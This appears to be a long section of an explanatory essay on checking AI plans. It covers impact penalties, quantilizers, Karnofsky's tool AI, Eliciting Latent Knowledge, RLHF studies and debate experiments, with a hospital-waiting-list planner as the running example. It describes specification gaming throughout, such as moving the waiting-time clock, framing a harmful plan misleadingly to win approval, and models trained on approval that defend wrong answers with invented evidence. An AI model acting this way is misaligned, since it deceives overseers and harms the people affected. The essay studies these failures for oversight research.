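In the hospital board's case, a penalty for taking options away from patients would rule out turning two of them away. But starting the waiting-time clock later takes no option from any patient, and the board could reverse it with a memo. A general penalty on change might even favour it. All five plans cut the average wait to 10 weeks, but hiring surgeons alters budgets, contracts and rotas, while the new clock rule alters one line in a database. A planner that breaks the tie by choosing the plan with the least impact will probably change the clock. Impact measures are therefore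 much better at preventing destruction than at preventing a planner from faking success through a small change.

These penalties also work poorly for goals that require large changes. The omelette is an easy case because its reward is large and its mess is small. A cure for cancer would change how long people live, what they save for retirement and how hospitals spend their money. A penalty weak enough to permit these changes would also permit unwanted changes of similar size, unless someone specified which changes were intended. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of freezing every unmentioned attribute had a similar drawback, since it could leave the planner with nothing to improve.

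### Picking at random from the better plans

*Quantilizers* (2016), by Jessica Taylor, proposes weakening the search itself. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each action a probability, for example the probability that a competent person would take it. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0, it acts more like an ordinary planner choosing from the same actions.

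The method limits harm even if the score doesn't mention the harm at all. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions below the cut-off get a probability of zero. For those above it, the quantilizer divides D(a) by q so that the probabilities again add up to 1. (At the cut-off itself it may have to keep only part of an action's probability.) So for every action,

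Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and h is never negative, multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, and it reaches that limit only if every harmful action scores well enough to be in the top fraction. If the trusted distribution causes disaster once in a million actions and q is 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000 for each action. A planner that always took the highest-scoring action would cause the disaster every time if a disastrous action scored highest. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very probably fine although nobody has checked any particular apple.

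A smaller q buys a higher score at the price of more risk. If the scores of trusted actions follow a normal distribution, the exchange looks like this:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the trusted average | Highest possible chance of disaster per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
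| 0.000001 | 4.9 | Certain |

Each tenfold reduction in q multiplies the possible risk by ten but raises the score by less than the previous reduction did. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same limit on harm can guarantee a better expected score.

The announcement also considers a simpler agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. Such an agent might build a second AI that maximizes the goal, since this would be an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would seldom do this if the action were very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2015, because people hand work to AI agents every day, and a distribution based on their present behaviour would give delegation a fairly high probability.

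### When the bound stops helping

The bound is useful only if harmful plans are rare enough in the trusted distribution. Suppose the hospital board uses the plans that experienced managers would propose, and one manager in fifty would quietly change the clock. With q at 0.01, the whole top 1 per cent could consist of plans to change the clock, and the bound would give no protection. Quantilizers therefore protect people much better against harms that are very rare in ordinary human conduct, such as flooding a building to fill a cauldron, than against common dishonesty.

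Repeated actions weaken the protection further. At 1 in 10,000 per action, the chance of at least one disaster could reach about 10 per cent over 1,000 actions and 63 per cent over 10,000. The risk can grow even faster when ordinary steps combine to cause a disaster. Suppose three steps together cause one, and a person takes each of them one time in 100. People then complete the sequence about once in a million attempts, but a quantilizer with q at 0.01 might take all three steps every time, because each could be its entire top 1 per cent. Choosing a complete plan at the start, instead of one action at a time, would bring the limit on the chance of disaster back to 1 in 10,000. But the trusted distribution must then cover complete plans, and a long plan has more opportunities to go wrong even when trusted people carry it out.

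Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that an acceptable average can hide serious harm if the trusted actions also do a lot of good that the score leaves out. Suppose half of the trusted actions have an unmentioned benefit of 100 and the other half an unmentioned harm of 100, so that the unmentioned effects average zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 picks only from that half and does 100 in unmentioned harm every time. A useful guarantee therefore also needs a limit on how much unmentioned good an action can do.

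Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks whose scores were faulty, using recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. In one task, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizing agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents in all three tasks by the intended standard. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, which ignores the score.

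A quantilizer loses the most performance when the best plans are ones people would almost never find themselves. If a competent research team would find a particular cure once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer has little chance of choosing it unless q is about one in a trillion. The bound on expected harm is then a trillion times the team's usual level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the loss of performance is likely to be significant, because the restriction applies to all the agent's planning, and that quantilizers are unlikely to add enough safety to justify it.

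### Tests on language models

Researchers seem to have done little to test either approach on agents built on language models, but a method similar to the quantilizer is already in common use. Gao, Schulman and Hilton generated n answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Because that answer was one of n ordinary draws, its chance of being harmful was at most n times that of a single draw. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q at 0.01. The limit applies whether or not the chosen answer is better than an ordinary one.

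*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) provides the closest test of impact measures. Its method keeps the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replaces the agent's ability to achieve other goals with ratings from a panel of weaker models. An action's penalty is the total difference between the panel's ratings of that action and its ratings of a cautious default. The penalty's weight rises after each violation and falls after each step without one, so that the long-run violation rate settles near a target the user chooses.

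Overman and Bayati tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the moves, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them. In one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

| Method | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
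| Penalty, target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Penalty, target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always take the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |

The looser target cut violations by about two-fifths with no apparent loss of reward, while the stricter one reduced reward by about a quarter. The method also kept violations near their targets in a test with coding agents.

But these results don't show that an agent can avoid harms nobody has listed. Each of the five raters had a named concern, such as honesty or fairness, and the cautious default was the move with the fewest violations from the benchmark's list of 13 kinds. Overman and Bayati also say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. It learns from violations after they happen, which is reasonable when the violations are lies in a game, but doesn't help if people can't survive the first mistake.

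Another way to weaken a planner is to train it to look less far ahead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who trained language-model agents without using any outcomes beyond a short horizon. The agents instead learned which steps were likely to be useful later from a supervisor's approval of each step. They avoided multi-step schemes for cheating the reward, including in a programming task. This training gives an agent no reason to take an odd-looking step now for the sake of a later reward, but the supervisor still has to recognise a bad step when the agent proposes it.

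## Why is it hard to check a plan against criteria the planner did not use?

If the hospital board can reliably spot and reject bad plans, an incomplete goal does little more than waste the board's time. This is the appeal of tool AI, which only proposes plans and leaves the decision to people.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

The best-known version of this idea comes from a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. The relevant part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its model. The software scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route "for whatever reason" can change the settings and look at another.

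Karnofsky called software like this a tool. He had already sketched a tool version of a general AI in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Simplified from Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the program is:

```
utility = a function for what the user seems to want
for every possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, fixed data)
    if utility(outcome) is the highest so far, remember this action
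report the best action
```

A tool plans the same way an agent does, except for the final step. An agent carries out the best action, while a tool breaks that action into parts and displays what it predicts at different times and under different conditions. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate choosing an action from carrying it out, since they do so in most software today.

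One advantage of the proposal is that people can reject a plan for reasons nobody wrote into the criteria, as when a driver rejects a route because it passes a house she would rather not see. People can also test a goal safely by reading the plans it leads to and changing the goal until those plans look good. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the program to trick anyone, since getting its plan adopted isn't one of the program's goals. He did think it would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user.

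### Deep Blue and the protein

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that explaining a plan so that people can check it is a hard problem. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, tells a player to move a pawn or lose the game. If the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, ending in positions that the machine has rated by a formula. Similarly, if a planner gives biologists a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, they may be unable to confirm for themselves even that the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

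The protein example is a little dated, because programs such as AlphaFold now predict the shapes of many proteins well. But biologists can't tell from a protein's shape alone whether it cures anything, so they would still have to test it.

Yudkowsky wrote that after a dozen answers they had to take on faith, users would decide to make "understandable" one of the planner's criteria. The score would then depend on what happens in a person's mind, which creates new ways to score well. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner tells him that he will certainly die of it soon. It predicts that he will believe this and end his life, which removes the disease at no cost.

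Each criterion allows a different failure. If the planner scores explanations by whether people end up believing accurate predictions, it can choose predictions that come true because people believe them, as in the patient's case. If it scores explanations only by how good the final outcome is, it may tell people something false that leads them to bring that outcome about. If it scores them by how happy people are, it has a reason to persuade people to take drugs.

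Karnofsky answered in the comments that the display should use a fixed procedure with no goal of its own. Users would ask "What will be its effect on ___?" and the program would look up the answer in its predictions. Yudkowsky doubted that a program could explain an alien plan in human terms without reasoning about which statements people would misunderstand. He pointed out that the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 others, and that nobody could easily say why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out.

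Since then, language models have made it much easier to put such questions in plain English, which supports Karnofsky's position. But developers train these models partly on answers that people rate highly, so the reporting step is no longer the neutral procedure he imagined.

In a comment on Karnofsky's original essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky also granted that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent. He objected that calling a program a tool does not make its mathematics safe. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools tend to turn into agents, in which case the approval step may not last.

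### Does the planner care whether people say yes?

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong imagined asking a superintelligent tool for plans to prevent human suffering. The list might start with hundreds of ways to kill everyone, go on to hundreds of ways to lobotomise everyone, and never reach a plan anybody wanted, such as curing all diseases. It would also be hard to tell what each plan would do, since an efficient plan would probably consist of steps like "fund that laboratory, send this email, type these commands". People would have to rely on the planner's summary, so the rules for a good summary would be as important as the goal itself, and as hard to write.

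People couldn't choose those rules by comparing summaries either, because they wouldn't know what the summaries left out. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong considered better than nothing.

He also argued that a tool would favour plans people could not bring themselves to stop. A plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude would score badly because people would stop it once they saw where it was leading. The plans that scored well would be irresistible, or people would see where they were leading only when it was too late.

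This last argument depends on a detail of the prediction step. The planner can predict what would happen if somebody carried a plan out, or it can predict what would happen if it showed the plan to the board. Suppose the board approves some plans more readily than others, and the average wait stays at 16 weeks if it says no (the chances of approval are invented):

| What the board sees | Chance of approval | Average wait if someone carries the plan out | Expected average wait if the planner shows this |
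|---|---|---|---|
| "Hire more surgeons" | 70% | 10 weeks | 11.8 weeks |
| "Turn away the two very ill patients" | 0% | 10 weeks | 16 weeks |
| The same plan, described as "concentrate on suitable patients" | 80% | 10 weeks | 11.2 weeks |

A planner that scores the results of showing a plan will choose the misleading description. One that scores the results of carrying the plan out has no reason to mislead, because all three entries then score 10 weeks. Karnofsky clearly meant the second kind, and commenters on both his and Armstrong's posts noticed that much depends on which kind is built. When Karnofsky asked which part of his program was worrying, Tallinn picked the prediction function. Whatever developers intend, if they reward a planner whenever people accept its plans, they are training it to score the results of showing a plan, as in the right-hand column.

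Even a planner with no reason to mislead can be hard to check, and the surgery example shows several separate causes.

### Effects the planner never predicted

A planner can only report predictions it has made. To score a plan by average wait, the surgery planner needs to know how many people are waiting, how many operations the theatres can hold and how long each operation takes. It does not need to predict who will die, which nurses will resign or what patients will tell their families. Its report that the average wait will fall to ten weeks may be accurate and still omit deaths, because the planner never calculated them.

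If the planner predicted every effect of a plan, nobody could read the result, so a useful report has to select the effects people care about. In his exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the program has no information that music is valuable, its report may omit the loss. If it lists every changed computer file as a precaution, it will also list changes to its own working files, and the list will be too long for the user to finish. Whoever writes the reporting step therefore needs much of the information that was missing from the goal.

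A planner that can answer questions in English is easier to work with. The board could let it search thousands of rotas with a crude model of the queue, then have it make much more detailed predictions about the three best plans. This should catch many omissions, as long as the board asks for the right details.

### Questions nobody asks

People checking a plan have an advantage over people writing a goal, because they have to think about only one plan. No board would write "do not change when the waiting-time clock starts" into a goal, but most members would object to a proposal that plainly included this change. However, the change could appear on page 60 as "bring referral dates into line with the regional standard", and a member would have to ask how that affects the recorded wait.

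People can also often recognise a bad result that they could not have described beforehand. A board member might never think to specify how the hospital should tell patients that it has cancelled their operations. But if she reads a draft text message telling a frightened man that his surgery is "deprioritised", she will know at once that something is wrong. This is a strong argument for having people approve plans, since they can apply values that nobody has managed to turn into criteria.

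But she has to see the message first, and a table of average waits gives her nothing to react to. The board would do better to skip another score and ask for a month-by-month account of what happens to one of the very ill patients and to everyone who leaves the list. This uses people's ability to recognise harm, though somebody still has to decide which patients to follow.

### Effects too complicated to follow

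Sometimes the board asks the right question but can't judge the answer. Suppose a plan pools the waiting lists of every hospital in the city and moves staff and patients between them each day. A board member asks whether this could spread drug-resistant infections from one intensive-care unit to another. The planner predicts that forty changes to cleaning, staffing and the order of surgeries will together reduce infections. No one on the board can follow the calculation, just as no chess player can read through Deep Blue's search tree.

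People trust Deep Blue's moves anyway, because they have seen it win. A track record can replace understanding when a planner does the same kind of job many times and its mistakes do little harm. The board might try the plan in two hospitals for three months and count infections. Such a trial would not work for a plan whose damage takes ten years to appear, or one that can only be tried once.

The board could also accept only plans it can understand. It would lose some good plans that way, and it would lose more of them with a more capable planner.

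### When the best-scoring plans are mostly harmful

As with a learned evaluator, the board's trust in an approved plan should depend on the share of submitted plans that are harmful. Suppose its check catches 95 per cent of harmful plans and passes every good one. If 1 per cent of submitted plans are harmful, about 0.05 per cent of approved plans are harmful. If 90 per cent of submitted plans are harmful, about 31 per cent of approved plans are.

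The check divides the odds of harm by 20 in both cases, from 1:99 to 1:1,980 in one and from 9:1 to 9:20 in the other.

A planner's search can raise the share of harmful plans from 1 per cent to 90 without making any more of them, since plans that sacrifice what the score leaves out often score well. Suppose that 1 per cent of all possible plans are harmful, that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful plans score 2 points higher on average than good ones. The share of harmful plans then depends on how high a score the planner demands before it submits a plan:

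| Plans submitted | Share that are harmful | Share of approved plans that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1% | 0.05% |
| Score at least 2 above the average good plan | 18% | 1.1% |
| At least 3 above | 54% | 5.6% |
| At least 4 above | 88% | 27% |
| At least 5 above | 98% | 70% |

A board that tested its check on ordinary proposals from managers would be near the top of this table. It could get excellent results and still badly overestimate how well the check would work on a powerful planner's proposals. The check may also be less accurate on those proposals, because the 95 per cent figure came from ordinary plans. If 90 per cent of plans were harmful and the check caught only half of them, about 82 per cent of the plans the board approved would be harmful.

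Asking for another plan after each rejection doesn't help. If 90 per cent of the plans are harmful, the first one to pass has a 31 per cent chance of being harmful, however many the board has rejected before it. If all the plans are harmful, as they are near the top of Armstrong's list, one will probably pass within fourteen attempts.

However, the board can treat a high rejection rate as a warning. It rejects about one plan in a hundred when 1 per cent are harmful, but 85 or 86 in a hundred when 90 per cent are. A board that keeps rejecting plans should therefore distrust the one it finally accepts, and revisit the goal instead of asking for more plans.

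### Should the planner know about the check?

A held-out criterion is a standard that people use to check a plan but the planner did not use to produce it. For example, the board might count how many people leave the waiting list without an operation. Nobody has told the planner about this number, and several kinds of bad plan would raise it, including plans that turn patients away, send them to other cities or press them to decline treatment. So if the number stays low, that is some evidence that the plan is not abusing patients in these ways.

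Suppose the number is high for plan after plan, and the board responds by adding it to the planner's criteria. This helps, because plans that simply turn people away will no longer win. But the planner may now schedule a brief, useless procedure for each of the very ill patients, who then leave the list having had an operation. Every plan passes the check, so the board can no longer learn much from it about how the hospital treats patients.

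If the board keeps the criterion from the planner, it has to reject many plans that the planner could have avoided. If it shares the criterion, the plans pass, but the check loses value as independent evidence. How much it loses depends on how closely the criterion matches the harm. The board would lose nothing by telling the planner if it cared only about how many people leave without an operation, but it does lose evidence if it uses that number as a sign of something broader.

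The users in Yudkowsky's story had this problem when they made "understandable" a criterion. A plan that people happen to understand is easier to check, but that may not be true of a plan chosen because people will feel they understand it.

The planner can also learn what the board looks for without anyone stating it, if developers train it on which plans the board approved. A superintelligent planner might even predict the board's questions from its general knowledge of people, in which case keeping the criterion secret would not protect the check. This matters most if the planner is trying to win approval. A planner that scores plans only by what would happen if someone carried them out could know every question the board will ask and still have no reason to prepare for them.

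### Is checking easier than producing?

All these difficulties might matter less if checking work generally took far less ability than producing it, as many researchers believe. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano disputes Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify a powerful AI's most important proposals, which he considers probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that research and development in almost any field shows that checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, lists the same principle among his reasons for hope in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022).

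Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Nobody can do this in practice, but a computer could check a proposed answer in a split second.

Computer scientists describe such cases with two classes of yes-or-no problem, P and NP. A computer can solve problems in P reasonably quickly, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, whenever the answer is yes, there is a proof that a computer can check reasonably quickly. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

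John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that this comparison shows much less than people think. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the comparison doesn't show that checking is easier than generating for other problems. His counterexample is that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

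Christiano replied that the person checking can be choosy. If he asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. If he asks for a program that stops, he can reject one he can't understand. Others in the discussion made a related point about proofs. It is easy to make a number that is the product of exactly two primes, but very hard to confirm that a large number is such a product unless its maker also supplies the primes. So a board could require the planner to supply evidence that makes its plan easy to check.

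This answers the counterexample, but it requires the board to refuse any plan that comes without such evidence. Some formal results also support Christiano, but only where people can state the standard exactly, so they don't help a board that doesn't know what to check for. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, prove a precise version of the common belief that finding true statements about a program's behaviour is harder than checking statements someone has supplied. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that a checker can make an otherwise intractable writing task manageable if it can tell whether an unfinished text could still be completed correctly.

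### Proving harm and proving safety

Wentworth's stronger argument is that showing a plan harms nobody requires checking everything it does, while showing that it turns a patient away takes only one example. Someone hiding a flaw therefore has to succeed in only one place. In computer science terms, the question of whether a plan is safe may look less like a problem in NP than one in co-NP, where quick proofs exist when the answer is no. There may be a short proof that a harmful plan is harmful, but not necessarily one that a safe plan is safe.

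Christiano and Wentworth disagreed about everyday cases for the same reason. Christiano observed that reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that reviewers and investigators are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if overlooking an error carried the death penalty. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write a paper either if making an error carried the same penalty.

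Christiano thinks people can use AI to exploit the difference between proving harm and proving safety. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one is usually easy once someone points it out. So an AI could look for flaws and people could judge the ones it finds, which is the idea behind debate and other forms of AI-assisted review. He challenged his critics to produce a flaw that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had explained it. He had looked at a contest in which programmers hide bad behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

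Wentworth thought this proved little, because people would not notice the flaws that fooled them. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people can hear one lawyer explain what is wrong with the other's case and still get it wrong. Another participant suggested that juries may instead go wrong because they misunderstand or ignore their instructions. Somebody else raised the more basic problem that people can check a flaw an AI reviewer reports, but when it reports none, they have to decide whether to believe it.

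Wentworth also uses the example of portable air conditioners. A single-hose model blows air out of the room, which draws warm air in from outside. In *Preregistration*, part of a dispute with Christiano about how bad this is, he notes that the official American rating gives 80 per cent of its weight to conditions in which it is only 3°F warmer outdoors than indoors. Single-hose models score 20 to 30 per cent lower than two-hose models. By one estimate he cites, that implies they hardly cool at all when the difference is 15°F. If that estimate is right, buyers can read the rating and use the machine every summer without discovering the flaw. Some bad results don't look bad even to the people living with them, unlike the cruel text message that the board member recognises at once.

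Neither side has shown that checking is easy or hard in general. For a particular plan, it matters more whether each serious harm leaves evidence that people can recognise when they see it. This will vary with the work. Carlsmith (2025), for example, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that some kinds of AI safety research are much easier to evaluate than others. In the surgery case, anyone can compare a falsified date with the original referral, but a slow loss of trust among patients may leave no record to check.

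### The diamond in the vault

A board that can't judge a plan's effects itself might hope to learn about them from the planner, which may have predicted them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, examined this possibility in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's doors, locks and other machinery, and the owners watch the diamond through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence that leads to footage the owners like.

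The owners can follow what the machinery does when the sequences of actions are simple, but a powerful search might find one too complicated for them to follow. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage looks perfect, so a plan that allows this scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. But to predict the footage correctly, the AI may have had to represent the thief, the theft and the picture, and the owners want to know what it has represented.

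They could train a second component, a reporter, to read the AI's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" For training, they would use cases in which they know the answer. The difficulty is that two quite different reporters would do equally well:

- One translates what the AI has represented into plain English, and says the diamond is gone whenever the AI has represented its removal.
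- The other works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and gives that answer.

The two reporters agree whenever the person's conclusion is correct, and the owners can label only those cases correctly. They disagree about the picture in front of the camera, where the owners most need the truth. More cameras and better-trained people would let the owners label harder cases. But the second reporter could learn to predict the conclusions of better-equipped people too, and it would give wrong answers wherever those people could still be fooled.

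The surgery board could face the same problem. If its members ask whether the plan looks after every patient, a reporter trained on their past judgements might output "yes" because the members would have concluded that from the figures, even if the planner has predicted two deaths. Unlike a planner that never calculated the deaths, this one has made the prediction, but the board has no reliable way to access it.

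Christiano and his colleagues looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and found ways each candidate might fail. Christiano writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that his research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong for the people involved, and that much of the hope lies in easier cases. In practice, training may well produce the reporter that translates, especially if the AI represents a missing diamond in a simple way. But the owners could not tell which reporter they had from its answers in training, because the other reporter would have given the same answers.

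## How well does checking work in experiments and in practice?

The owners of the vault could label only the cases they understood. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by choosing questions whose answers they know but the checker does not. They can then count how often a checker who knows less than the AI accepts a wrong answer. This research is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors.

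### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model on human approval affects human checking. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

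After training, people approved more of the models' work, but the share that was correct barely changed:

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, scored by a model of how people judge such arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, scored by a model of chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
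| Programs, scored on two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard when checking the trained models' work. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and they wrote programs that were harder to read. One wrong program from a trained model passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the untrained model's attempt.

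The model never saw the evaluators' tests in training, so those tests were held-out criteria. They still missed many wrong programs, probably because they had the same gaps as the training tests. Because Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually try two or three simple tests, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available. A hospital board that keeps its questions secret may have the same problem if those questions resemble the ones its planner trained on.

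The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each, and the evaluators had little time. The rise in errors among the ten students was only just statistically significant. Models trained on true correctness also misled people far less often, which suggests that faults in the reward caused much of the problem. A detector that almost perfectly identified deliberately sabotaged programs did little better than chance on the programs in this study, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read the truth from a model's internal calculations.

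### How debate works

AI can also help the people doing the checking. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who discussed hard questions with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it.

Debate gives the checker a second AI, whose job is to find fault with the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game:

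1. Two AI agents receive the same question or proposed action.
2. Each agent states its answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the statements and picks the agent that said the most useful true thing.
5. Each agent learns to maximize its own chance of winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

Suppose one agent tells the hospital board that a plan to "concentrate on suitable patients" is safe. The other replies that two very ill patients will get no operation. The first answers that a hospital in another city will take them, and the second points out that the other hospital has no intensive-care beds. The board can check that last point with a phone call, without reading the rest of the plan. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and if they are right, an agent's best way to win the debate is to tell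 the truth.

A short debate can settle a large question because the opponent chooses which part to dispute. Suppose an agent says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. It must also say how many are in each half of the range. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The agent then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 such steps, the agents disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

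In complexity theory, a judge working alone can check solutions to problems in NP. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes co-NP, so in theory debate can settle the claim that a plan harms nobody. The agent defending the plan wins if its opponent can't name a harm that the judge would recognise. But the theorem also assumes a judge that follows an exact rule, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates judged by people.

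They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs saw a whole digit, and each argued for a different label by revealing three pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 per cent after a debate. Its accuracy after a debate fell to 74.4 per cent when the lying program could change its false label partway through. Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

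*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that the winner of a debate is obvious when the question is how to solve a set of equations, but much less so when it is which of two immigration policies does more good. The board's choice between making eight patients wait slightly longer and making two wait much longer resembles the immigration question.

### Stories the judge can't read

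According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve judges' answers to reading questions in early experiments. The best-known positive result came later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not see. The debaters could see and quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, some judges heard only a "consultant", a single AI assigned to argue for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

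| Help the judge received | Accuracy of language-model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) connects consultancy with automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The results also show that letting judges abstain is useful. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and the judges had answered 94 per cent of those correctly.

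But the debaters' only advantage was that they could read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions in which the debaters had no extra information. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four language models of varying strength judged. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

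The more demanding comparison is with a judge that simply answers the question itself. Debate helped most judges when they could not see a relevant article, but letting them read the article helped more. When nobody had hidden information, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Effect of debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Somewhat better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
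| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues also considered cases in which the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen, much as a planner presents its own plan. When a consultant argued alone, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued against it, they noticed many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

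A hospital board has both kinds of disadvantage, because it lacks the planner's data on beds and referrals and can't follow the planner's calculations about infection. The experiments suggest that debate would help more with the missing data than with the calculations, especially if the debaters could quote the hospital's records.

### When does a critic help?

Newer experiments partly explain the mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used programming and logic tasks whose answers a computer could check. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In two pairings of models, debate had no effect, and the judges did far less checking of their own once a critic joined in. Extra rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, and a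 single independent critique gave most of the benefit of debate with less computation.

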